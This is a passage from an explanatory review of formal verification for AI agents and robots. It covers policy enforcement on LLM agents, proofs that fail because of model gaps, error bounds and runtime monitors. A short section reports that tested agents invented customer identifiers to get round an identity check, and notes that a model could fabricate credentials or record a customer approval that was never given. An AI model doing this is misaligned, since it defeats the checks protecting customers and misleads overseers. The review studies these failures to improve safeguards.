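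Another system in the review, ProbGuard, uses earlier runs to estimate how likely the language model's possible behaviours are, rather than assuming that it may do anything. This lets ProbGuard warn of a likely violation before it happens. In one test with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. However, its predictions depend on new runs resembling the earlier ones.

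### From written policies to formulas

Shops and airlines write their policies in ordinary language, so the policies have to be translated into formulas before these tools can enforce them. Language models can do this, but they can write a grammatical formula that means the wrong thing.

Dantas and colleagues report figures from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o produced grammatical PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations matched the meaning of the reference version. The best specially trained model matched it 34.2% of the time. If a designer verifies a plan against a wrong translation, the proof may be flawless but apply to a different problem.

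These figures are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a planning problem is a different kind of text from a refund policy. Kamath and colleagues asked the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the Agent-C rules for the shop from the written policy. With these rules, an agent using the small language model Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same results as with the researchers' own rules. This is encouraging, but two sets of rules can give the same results on 115 tasks and still differ on the next one. The rules Claude wrote tended to include extra checks.

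A formula can be grammatically valid and still express the wrong kind of rule, as happened with the rule-based translator in *AgentVerify*. The translator relies on keywords, taking "never" as a sign of a prohibition and "eventually" as a sign of a liveness property. All the formulas it produced were valid, but it identified the right category of rule for only 87.0% of the 23 requirements in the main test. Researchers at MPI-SWS are working on a harder version of the problem, translating long procedure manuals into compliance checks that a solver has validated.

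People make mistakes in translation too. Allegrini and colleagues describe one of their reachability properties as "It is always possible to reach a state in which the Host Agent replies". Their formula, EF(*response*), requires only that a reply be possible from the starting state. A system that could get permanently stuck after its first mistake would satisfy the formula but not the sentence. The correct formula for "always possible" is AG EF(*response*).

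Kamath and colleagues give a formula for a policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check whether the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the refund tool would have to check both.

### Blocking unsafe actions without finishing the task

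Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) also used τ-bench in *The Verifier Tax*, but a language model, instead of a solver, checked each action. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In their strictest design, the same model plans the next step, writes the tool call and then checks the call against the policy. It has to revise any call it rejects.

According to the abstract, this intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the checker added some safety but not goal achievement. After an action is blocked, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish, which these agents rarely did. After at least one intervention, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the simpler tasks, and in the more complex shop tasks the rate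 was close to zero.

The gain in safety may also be smaller than 94% suggests. According to the same paper's introduction, 94% is the share of conversations in which the checker intercepted something, so those conversations could still have contained other violations. And after three failed attempts in one turn, the software ran the last call anyway so that the conversation could continue. Sah and colleagues counted the resulting violations and found that most violations by the more successful agents involved invented customer identifiers, which the agents used to get round the identity check.

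Other results on τ-bench suggest that the trade-off depends on how the enforcement works. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, which uses a separate language model to judge whether actions comply with a written policy. With Qwen3-32B on the shop tasks, DynaGuard raised compliance from 37.7% to 77.1% but cut the share of tasks completed within the policy from 25.5% to 9.6%, a drop that didn't occur in the airline tasks. Agent-C doubled that share, and it helped even Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than both models that Sah and colleagues used. The cause can't be isolated because the two studies differ in too many ways, including which language model played the customer. But enforcing rules doesn't seem to make low completion unavoidable.

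Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for nine of the field's main claims on a scale from Very Low to High. Seven get the lowest rating, including the results on PDDL and on blocked actions, which means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The other two, rated Moderate, are that translations into temporal logic are grammatical more than 90% of the time and that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. The review probably missed relevant work, since a repeat search turned up ten eligible studies that the first had not found. The ratings apply to measurements and not to theorems, so testing Agent-C on only two kinds of business doesn't weaken its guarantee about the order of calls. But those tests are the only evidence that its agents remain useful.

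### Who passed the identity check?

"No refund before an identity check" can mean several things, and a designer who takes the words literally will leave gaps. Each row of this table adds a condition to the rows above it:

| Before a refund, the software requires that | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| the agent has called the identity check | the check may have failed |
| the check has succeeded | someone may have proved their own identity and asked for the refund on another customer's order |
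| the check found the customer who placed the order | the money may go to a different account |
| the refund goes to the original payment method | the person in the conversation may not be that customer |

Agent-C can express and enforce all four conditions, because each concerns a tool call or a fact in the shop's records. For example, a made-up customer ID fails the third condition unless it happens to belong to the person who placed the order.

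The last problem is impersonation. In τ-bench, the agent confirms a customer's identity from an email address, or from a name and postcode. In one test case, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera. If a former flatmate who knows her email address contacts the shop and writes the same messages, the software records the same trace. Any rule about the trace, however carefully written, therefore accepts both conversations or rejects both.

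The language model can also supply false evidence itself, for example by generating an email address that the customer never gave. The software could prevent this by accepting only addresses that appear in the customer's own messages, but such checks are rare. Of seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, six don't address whether credentials are genuine, and the seventh, Agent-C, does so only partially. Customer approval raises the same problem. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records in the trace that the customer has agreed to an action. Since the language model controls when the tool is called, a rule that requires this call before a purchase guarantees a record of approval, but not that the customer approved.

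To prove that impostors never get refunds, the designer has to add the environment assumption that only the account's owner can pass the check. Sending a code to the customer's phone would make this more believable, because an impostor would need the phone as well as the address. But it would still be an assumption about people, and the shop would have to find out how often it is false. If one in 200 successful checks were by the wrong person, impostors would have requested about 100 of 20,000 refunds, even though the software followed the rule every time.

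The designer can also make the assumption matter less. If refunds can go only to the original payment method, an impostor who passes the check sends the money back to the real customer. The impostor may still see the customer's order details or return something the customer wanted to keep, but has much less to gain. This protection disappears if the rule also allows refunds to any gift card.

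## Why is a proof only as good as its model, and how have proofs failed?

The delivery robot's safety proof has a gap like the one that lets an impostor collect a refund. The robot follows the rule "while carrying a parcel for A, step left; hand it over on arrival", and the proof shows that it is never in office A with a parcel for A. Suppose someone in office A is on the phone when a parcel arrives, and puts it back on the robot to deal with later. The robot now has a parcel for A, so it steps left and falls down the stairs. Every line of the proof is correct, but the model doesn't include a step in which a person in an office gives the robot a parcel.

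The general argument goes like this:

1. The theorem is about the model. It shows that no trace of the model contains a fall.
2. The theorem applies to the real robot only if everything relevant that can happen in the building also happens in some trace of the model. In other words, the model has to be an over-approximation of the world.
3. Whether it is depends on wheels, floors and people. That is an empirical question, which no proof inside the model can settle.
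4. So the proof justifies no more confidence in the robot than the designer has in the model.

Which details are relevant to a model depends on the agent's task and on what is being proved. In an example from *Designing Agents*, the model of a robot that keeps to the middle of a corridor may not need to include the robot's width, but the width may be crucial if the robot has to get round a tight corner. For a safety proof, the designer can leave out any detail that could never lead to a bad state.

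Proving that the model over-approximates a more detailed one doesn't avoid the third step, because the detailed model then has to match the building. Observation can refute the claim that the model covers everything relevant but can never fully confirm it, just as it can never fully confirm that "the robot never falls".

The fourth step can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the model covers everything relevant, and *q* the probability that the robot is safe anyway if it doesn't. If the proof is correct, the robot is safe with probability

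*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If *p* is 0.9, the proof alone supports 90% confidence. The robot may well be safer than that, since not every error in a model leads to a fall, but evidence for this has to come from elsewhere, such as trials. Small doubts also add up, so if the model depends on ten independent assumptions that are each 99% likely to be true, *p* is only about 0.9.

### The dispute over program verification

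Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about the value of such proofs long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that proofs about programs would never earn anyone's trust. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, retell it and use the result, but proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would read them. They predicted that no automatic verifier would ever return the message "VERIFIED" for a real program, because anything that large and complex has faults.

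That prediction turned out to be wrong. Engineers have since verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. Computers check such proofs, so nobody has to read them line by line. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when an editor wanted to reprint the paper in a collection of classics, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach". Lamport had replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, and later commented that it made excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineering that ignored verification and an unrealistic view of verification. Lamport said that only the most naive supporters of verification held that view, but admitted that there were quite a few of them.

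Some of the paper's other points have lasted better. A customer's requirement is informal and a program is formal, so someone has to make an informal step from one to the other. Real requirements can also be very complicated. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay.

De Millo and his co-authors also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure that a system can't fail remove its safeguards, so it fails badly when it does fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. For the same reason, the owners of the delivery robot should keep a gate at the top of the stairs even if they have a proof that the robot will never go there.

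Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, focuses on the gap between model and world. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers hadn't foreseen. Nobody had verified the system, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have helped, because the specification would have omitted the moon too.

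Smith pictures the model as sitting between the computer and the world. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of the model, so a proof that the program meets its specification covers only the link between computer and model. Smith therefore wanted to replace "correctness" with "relative consistency". A simulation has the same limitation, because programmers build the simulated world from the model.

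The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but argued that a program running on a machine is a physical cause of physical effects. He therefore concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defends verification by pointing out that physicists also prove theorems about models. Newton's laws don't describe electrons or black holes, but they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

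Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, answers the claim of impossibility more briefly, with a counterexample. If a specification is so weak that everything satisfies it, a one-line proof can show that a real program on a real machine satisfies it. The counterexample is valid, though such a proof is useless. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, recommends using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on the machine, and adds that every program has a context of use, whether or not anyone has stated it.

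Smith had already conceded that trying to prove a program correct is very useful, because designers have to spell out their model and often find mistakes along the way. So the two sides mostly agree that a proof is conditional on its model, but disagree about how much a conditional guarantee is worth. That depends on how many errors proofs remove and how often their assumptions are false.

### A racing car and a shiny wall

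Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified controllers for a small self-driving racing car and then tested them on the real car. The car had to drive along hallways and take right-angled turns. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which uses lasers to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction. A neural network turned 21 of these distances into a steering angle.

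The model had one set of equations for the car's motion and another for the sensor. It assumed that every ray goes straight to a wall and returns the right distance. The property to prove was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway can drive for seven seconds, long enough to get round one corner, without coming within 30 centimetres of a wall.

The researchers trained 12 networks of this kind, and their tool verified seven of them. For the other five it ran out of time or crashed, which doesn't mean that those networks were unsafe. They then gave each network ten runs in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway as it was. Adding up their results gives these totals for runs in which the car didn't hit a wall:

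| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Hallway as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

According to the theorem, the verified networks should never have crashed. They did because the model didn't allow for reflective surfaces. A ray that hits one can bounce away, and the sensor then reports that there is nothing in that direction. This still happened occasionally after the researchers had covered most of the surfaces.

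With the reflective surfaces covered, the unverified networks did about as well as the verified ones, so these runs don't show that the verified networks were safer. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when no reflections occur. In the unmodified hallway, one verified network avoided the walls in none of its ten runs and another in two, while two unverified networks each avoided them in eight.

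How hard a network was to verify may be a better guide to how well it performs. The tool divides the starting strip into small pieces and checks each one separately. The two verified networks that did badly required pieces 2 millimetres wide, which suggests they react strongly to small changes in their input. For the other five, pieces of 5 millimetres were enough, and those networks avoided the walls in 45 of 50 runs in the unmodified hallway. But the researchers trained the two groups with different algorithms, which may explain the difference instead.

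Once they understood the fault, they reproduced it in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, and one of the two fragile networks was then safe in only 24% of runs. This fits Smith's point about simulation, because the simulation could show the problem only after someone had seen it in the real hallway and added it to the model. They could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

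### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers keep copies of the same data, and the copies must stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. Protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right.

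The researchers read the code and tested the systems under awkward conditions, for example by duplicating messages and interrupting writes to disk. They found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tested the wrong piece of data and always passed |
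| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. One of the other two arose because Chapar's verified algorithm relied on a network that delivers each message once, while the servers used a kind of messaging that can deliver the same message twice. When that happened, a server could apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one, so a user might see a reply but not the message it answered. Chapar's developers responded, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model requires, but the network in use did not.

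Another crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. When a server tried to catch up after falling more than 500,000 requests behind, the code ran out of stack memory. The verification didn't cover memory use. Paulson writes that the evidence suggests people don't find bugs in verified code. That is fair for the properties someone has proved, but verified code can still fail in other ways.

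Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. They also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs in their sample were in the protocols. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, all four had protocol bugs, which suggests that proof had removed a kind of error that experienced engineers still make.

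Their explanation is that verification adds redundancy. In ordinary software, one mistake in the code is enough to cause a failure. A verified component violates its specification only if there is a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it. The connecting code has no such protection, but it was typically only a few hundred lines long, so it is a practical place to concentrate testing. The researchers' own testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

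### Two proofs with a gap between them

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges a few messages, called a handshake, with the access point. The two devices confirm that they both know the password, and they agree on a key for encrypting what they send. Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and that an attacker can't impersonate either device. The encryption method had also been proved secure.

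Vanhoef (2017) nevertheless found a way for a nearby attacker to read encrypted traffic. The attack didn't contradict either theorem, because the handshake model left out the step in which a device starts to use the key. The security of the encryption depended on how devices carried out that step. Vanhoef pointed out that the handshake and the encryption had not been proven secure in combination.

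This is harder to spot than a false assumption about a wall or a network, because both proofs were right about the parts they covered. The delivery robot could have the same problem. One team might prove that its route planner never chooses the stairwell, and another that its motors follow the planner's latest instruction, without anyone modelling what happens to that instruction when the robot restarts.

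The Wi-Fi standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) later presented the first model detailed enough to reveal the attack, and used it to examine whether the patches work. But a proof about the standard doesn't cover every device. Vanhoef describes one widely used program that was still vulnerable, and concludes that implementations need formal verification too.

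### Causes of failure

We can sort these failures by what was wrong:

| Cause | Examples | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | The network delivers a message twice; a person puts a parcel back on the robot | Trials in the real environment, especially under unusual conditions |
| Wrong numbers | The robot's wheel fails one time in five instead of one in ten | Measurement, repeated as parts wear out |
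| Faulty sensing | A shiny wall looks like empty space; the moon looks like missiles | Comparison with a different kind of sensor |
| Wrong specification | A check looks at the wrong data; a refund rule accepts any gift card | Examples that the specification ought to reject |
| Faulty tools | A program reports success after the prover crashes | A false claim that the tool ought to reject |

Smith's examples of traffic lights show that even a simple machine can fail in more than one of these ways. Sensors under the road detect the metal in waiting vehicles, so they often miss bicycles, which is faulty sensing. Smith once saw the lights change when a tractor was only halfway across a junction. The sensors may have worked correctly, but the crossing time in the model was too short.

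In the cases of missing behaviour, wrong numbers and faulty sensing, the model leaves out something that happens in reality. Adding possibilities to the model can help, but it makes the property harder to prove. If the model of the racing car had allowed any ray to go missing at any time, the tool might not have been able to verify any network. A designer who knows roughly how wrong the model could be can sometimes prove a weaker guarantee that allows for the error.

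A wrong specification or a faulty tool can make a proof worthless even if the model is perfect. Smith gives the example of a program that has to find two numbers, *A* and *B*, whose product is a given number *C*. For *C* = 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. The program has been proved correct, and its answer meets the specification. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

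It is hard to say which cause matters most. The system-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, holds that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", but only two of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications. However, Leveson is talking about accidents, often in complex physical systems, while Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three research prototypes whose purpose was much easier to define.

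### Empty proofs

A proof can also succeed without showing anything. Suppose two engineers each add an assumption about the delivery robot's door. One assumes it is open whenever the robot is in the mail room. The other, for fire safety, assumes it is shut unless the robot is in office B. The robot starts in the mail room, where the door would have to be both open and shut, so no trace satisfies both assumptions.

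No trace can then violate "assumption → guarantee", so a model checker would confirm both that the robot delivers every parcel and that it never delivers any. The robot in the earlier example had to jam its own door to make its assumption false, but here the assumptions fail before the robot does anything, so every controller passes.

A requirement can be empty in the same way. If the designer forgets to include parcel arrivals in the model, no parcel ever waits, so any controller satisfies the requirement "Every waiting parcel eventually gets delivered."

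The designer can easily detect both mistakes by having the checker search for a trace that satisfies all the assumptions and for one in which a parcel is waiting. If the checker finds neither, the successful proof means nothing.

But such checks can't detect an assumption that can hold in the model but never holds in the real building. Someone has to observe the building to find that out. Suppose a proof assumes that the mail room is empty at some point every day. Some of the model's traces satisfy this assumption, but if the real mail room always has a backlog, the guarantee never applies.

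Fonseca and colleagues found empty proofs in real systems. In one of Chapar's test programs, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message saying it is there. A second user who sees the message should be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo wasn't blank, but it instead checked the message, which it had already read, so no fault in the system could make the check fail.

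A more serious failure occurred in the software that ran IronFleet's verifier. The verifier printed a summary of the errors it had found, followed by a second message if the prover had crashed. The software stopped reading after the summary, so it missed the crash message. Because a crashed prover finds no errors, the software then reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its package contained incompatible files.

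One way to find empty proofs is to damage the system on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet's code to switch off the mechanism that stops a server from carrying out a repeated request twice. The verifier still accepted the program, which showed that the specification didn't require that mechanism. IronFleet's developers said they had known this and didn't consider it a bug, but they added a comment to warn users. The designer of the delivery robot could run the same test by deleting the instruction to hand over parcels on arrival, and if the safety proof still succeeds, something is wrong with it.

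### When AI writes the program and the proof

*Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an article from Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, argues that AI is making proofs abundant and that the remaining problem is trust. A sound checker can catch faulty proofs, as with the invariants that a language model suggested, so the proof itself is not the main worry.

The specification and the assumptions are harder to check. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) discusses faults in software based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. The post recommends starting from a formal specification, and estimates that programmers who didn't would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs. But it points out that the code is only as solid as the assumptions of the person or language model that wrote it.

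An old objection from De Millo and his co-authors matters more here. They argued that showing a program agrees with its specification has value only if the two have independent origins. Suppose a shop owner asks for "no refunds after 30 days", meaning 30 days after delivery. If one language model writes both the program and the specification so that they count from the order date, the proof will succeed, but customers with slow deliveries will lose their refunds. The redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues describe works only if mistakes in the program and the specification are unlikely to match.

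### Writing down the assumptions

Since no proof can remove its own assumptions, the best a designer can do is to list them and find evidence for each. The developers of seL4 publish the assumptions behind their proof. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the system, what there is still to test when all of its functions are verified. Klein's answer included:

- code inside the verified system that the proof takes for granted
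- versions of the system that the proof doesn't cover
- whether the verified functions do what people intended
- speed and other properties that involve time
- how the system works together with other software

A list like this lets users compare the assumptions with their own circumstances. Chapar's users, for instance, could have checked whether their network ever delivers a message twice.

For the delivery robot's safety proof, part of the list might look like this:

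| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each command moves the robot exactly one place | It could slide from the mail room past office A into the stairwell | Trials on the actual floor, wet and dry |
| The robot knows where it is | It could step left from office A, believing it is in the mail room | A marker at each place that the robot has to read |
| Handing over a parcel always works | It could keep a parcel for A and step into the stairwell | A sensor that detects whether the tray is empty |
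| Nobody gives the robot a parcel outside the mail room | The same | Watching how people in the offices treat the robot |

The proof needs the last two assumptions, which are about parcels, only because the robot's rule is to step left whenever it is carrying a parcel for A. If the designer changes the rule so that the robot steps left only from the mail room, it will never try to leave office A towards the stairs, whatever it is carrying. The proof then no longer needs those two assumptions, and someone on the phone can safely put the parcel back.

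## How much of a guarantee survives a wrong model, and can the error be noticed in time?

With the new rule, the delivery robot's safety proof no longer depends on how people handle parcels, but it still assumes that each command moves the robot exactly one place. Suppose the cleaners start polishing the floor, which the model doesn't account for. On one in 10,000 trips to office A, the robot now slides past the office and down the stairs. The proof that it never falls no longer applies, but the designer still wants to know how large the risk is and whether anyone could notice the problem before a fall.

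### How small errors add up

To compare the model with reality one step at a time, we need a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The total variation between two probability distributions μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set *S* of outcomes:

*d*(μ, ν) = max |μ(*S*) − ν(*S*)|

In the model, a trip to office A ends there with probability 1. On the polished floor, it ends there with probability 0.9999 and in the stairwell with probability 0.0001. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.0001.

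Suppose the total variation between model and reality is at most ε at every step, whatever has happened so far. The error over *H* steps then has a limit:

1. Two distributions that differ by at most ε have at least 1 − ε of their probability in common. We can therefore imagine drawing the model's next state and the real next state together, in such a way that they are the same with probability at least 1 − ε.
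2. If both histories start in the same state, they still agree after *H* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ.
3. As long as they agree, any event has either happened in both or in neither. Its probability in reality therefore differs from its probability in the model by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.
4. This is never more than *H*ε, which is easier to work out.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the same bound for a more general case, in which the two models need not have the same states. They also showed that it can't be improved without further assumptions. The robot on the polished floor reaches the bound exactly. If we count each trip to office A as one step, the figures are:

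| Trips to office A | Chance of a fall in the model | Chance on the polished floor | Simple bound *H*ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 63% | 100% |

At 20 trips a day, the robot makes 1,000 trips in 50 working days and 10,000 in about two years. As the number of trips grows, the chance of a fall approaches 100%.

The designer can also use the bound to set a target for ε. An ε of one in a million is enough to keep the risk below 1% over 10,000 trips. But to be 95% confident that ε is that small by counting falls, the designer would need about three million trips without a fall, because a robot that falls on one trip in a million has a 5% chance of completing that many. Measuring how far the robot slides on each trip would probably be quicker.

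### Claims about unlimited time

As *H* grows, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ approaches 1, so the bound gives no information about unlimited time. But some claims about unlimited time survive even large errors. For example, the robot that waits at a randomly opening door will deliver its parcel with probability one even if the door's chance of opening at each step is one in 1,000 instead of one half. The average wait rises from two steps to 1,000.

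The same holds for any finite model in which the agent can reach the goal from every state it might get into. If the model has *n* states, each state has a route to the goal of at most *n* steps. Let *p* be the smallest probability of any step on these routes. From any state, the agent reaches the goal within *n* steps with probability at least *pⁿ*. The chance that it fails in *k* successive periods of *n* steps is at most (1 − *pⁿ*)ᵏ, which approaches zero as *k* grows. A wrong value of *p* changes the estimate of how long this takes, but the agent still eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 as long as the true value isn't zero.

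An error about which steps are possible is more serious. Suppose the model gives the door a one-in-a-million chance of opening at each step, but someone has locked it for good. The model is off by only a millionth per step, yet the probability of delivery is one in the model and zero in the building. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the probability of reaching a goal can be 0, ½ or 1 however small ε is. The polished floor is the opposite error. The building has a step that the model lacks, and any chance of sliding, however small, makes "never" false.

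Many claims with no time limit give a probability between zero and one, such as the probability of ever reaching the goal. If the model is right about which states make the goal impossible to reach, the error in that probability is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the agent reaches the goal or can no longer do so. Spork and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved.

For example, in the model of the robot with the faulty wheel, each step towards office B succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot has an 89% chance of arriving without falling. If the true probability for each step is 0.8, ε is 0.1. The model's expected number of steps is about 2.1, so the 89% is off by at most 21 percentage points. The robot therefore still has at least a 68% chance of arriving without falling, and its actual chance is 76%.

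### A safe distance between cars

Errors in a model without probabilities can sometimes be easier to deal with, because the designer can allow for them with a margin. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules for self-driving cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argue that counting accidents cannot establish that such cars are safe. To show that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours, its makers would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever they changed the software.

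RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in an accident, since a car with others on every side can't stop them from hitting it. The aim is to prove that it never causes one. The simplest rule concerns a car following another in the same lane. The follower must leave a distance of at least

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the follower's speed and *w* the leader's. The formula assumes that the leader suddenly brakes at up to *c*. The follower takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b* or more. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it responds, the third is the distance it needs to stop, and the last is the distance the leader covers while stopping.

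Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 6 and *c* is 8. The follower covers 21 metres before it brakes and 40.3 metres while braking, and the leader covers 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 36.3 metres.

The proof first shows that this distance is enough for a single stop. Since the leader brakes harder than the follower has to, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The proof then covers the whole journey by requiring the follower to brake whenever the gap becomes too short, until it is long enough again, so no collision can happen in between. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked a version of this proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their invariant is that the follower could always stop before reaching the point where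 the leader would stop.

If one of the numbers is wrong, we can calculate how much longer the gap should have been:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3 m |
| The leader can brake at 10 | 41.3 m |
| The follower takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 51.3 m |
| The follower can brake at only 4 | 56.5 m |
| The leader can stop instantly | 61.3 m |

A follower that leaves five extra metres is still safe if the leader brakes at 10 instead of 8. A designer who assumes that the leader can stop instantly doesn't need to know anything about its brakes, but the follower must then leave a longer gap. If each car is 4.5 metres long, a lane can carry about 1,760 cars an hour when the leader is assumed to brake at 8, but only about 1,090 when it is assumed to stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the assumed values, because these determine what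 each driver may assume about the others. They also suggest different values for wet or icy roads.

### Ranges instead of exact numbers

Designers can also build a margin for error into a probabilistic model by giving each probability a range. They then have to prove that a guarantee holds for the worst combination of probabilities within those ranges. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) surveys such models, which researchers in AI and in formal verification developed separately.

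Suppose the designer of the robot with the faulty wheel knows only that each step succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. The designer can then guarantee a 76% chance that the robot reaches office B without falling, which is the value for 0.8, even if the true probability is 0.9.

More data narrows the range. If the wheel fails in 10 of 100 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 84% to 96%, and the guarantee is 82%. If it fails in 100 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 88% to 92%, and the guarantee is 87%. Both guarantees also assume that the true rate lies within the interval and that the wheel has not worn down since the trials.

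A designer can allow for steps that may or may not exist by giving them probability ranges that include zero, but this can make a proof impossible. If the chance that the door opens is between 0 and ½, the worst case is a door that never opens, so the designer can't prove that office B ever gets a parcel. If the chance of sliding into the stairwell is between 0 and one in 10,000 on each trip to office A, the designer can no longer prove that the robot never falls. A program that looks for the safest controller would choose one that never goes to office A, even if the floor isn't slippery.

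### Noticing that the model is wrong

The designer can also watch for errors while the robot is running, instead of allowing for every possible error in advance. How soon they can notice one depends on what they record. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the robot runs on the floor in the model or on the polished floor, and an observer has to guess from the trace which floor it was. Bian and Abate proved that the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½*d*, where *d* is the total variation between the two distributions of traces. After 1,000 trips, *d* is 9.5%, so even an ideal observer is right only about 55% of the time.

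The observer does so badly because the trace records only which place the robot is in, so the first sign of the polish is a fall. Recording the robot's speed while it brakes could show the problem much earlier.

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed a way to derive such checks from the model itself. Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. The level is *x*, the maximum is *m*, and a controller sets the flow *f* at least once every *T* seconds. A negative *f* drains the tank. In the model, the controller can choose any flow between −1 and (*m* − *x*)/*T*, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision.

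An alarm that sounded only when the level left the range from 0 to *m* would come too late. ModelPlex instead checks whether each change in the measurements is one the model allows. If the level changes from *x* to *x*′ in time *t*, the conditions for the tank are:

- −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*T*
- *x*′ = *x* + *ft*
- *x* ≥ 0, *x*′ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T*

Checking these conditions while the system is running takes only simple arithmetic, because a theorem prover has already proved that any change that satisfies them is a possible step of the model. The safety proof therefore covers that change. In practice, the second condition needs some tolerance, since no measurement fits a model exactly.

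ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A model monitor compares successive measurements, as above. A controller monitor checks each command before the machine carries it out, as a shield does. A prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the world deviated from the model by up to a set amount before the next check. If up to 0.05 units of extra water per second might enter the tank, the prediction monitor allows a flow of at most (*m* − *x*)/*T* − 0.05.

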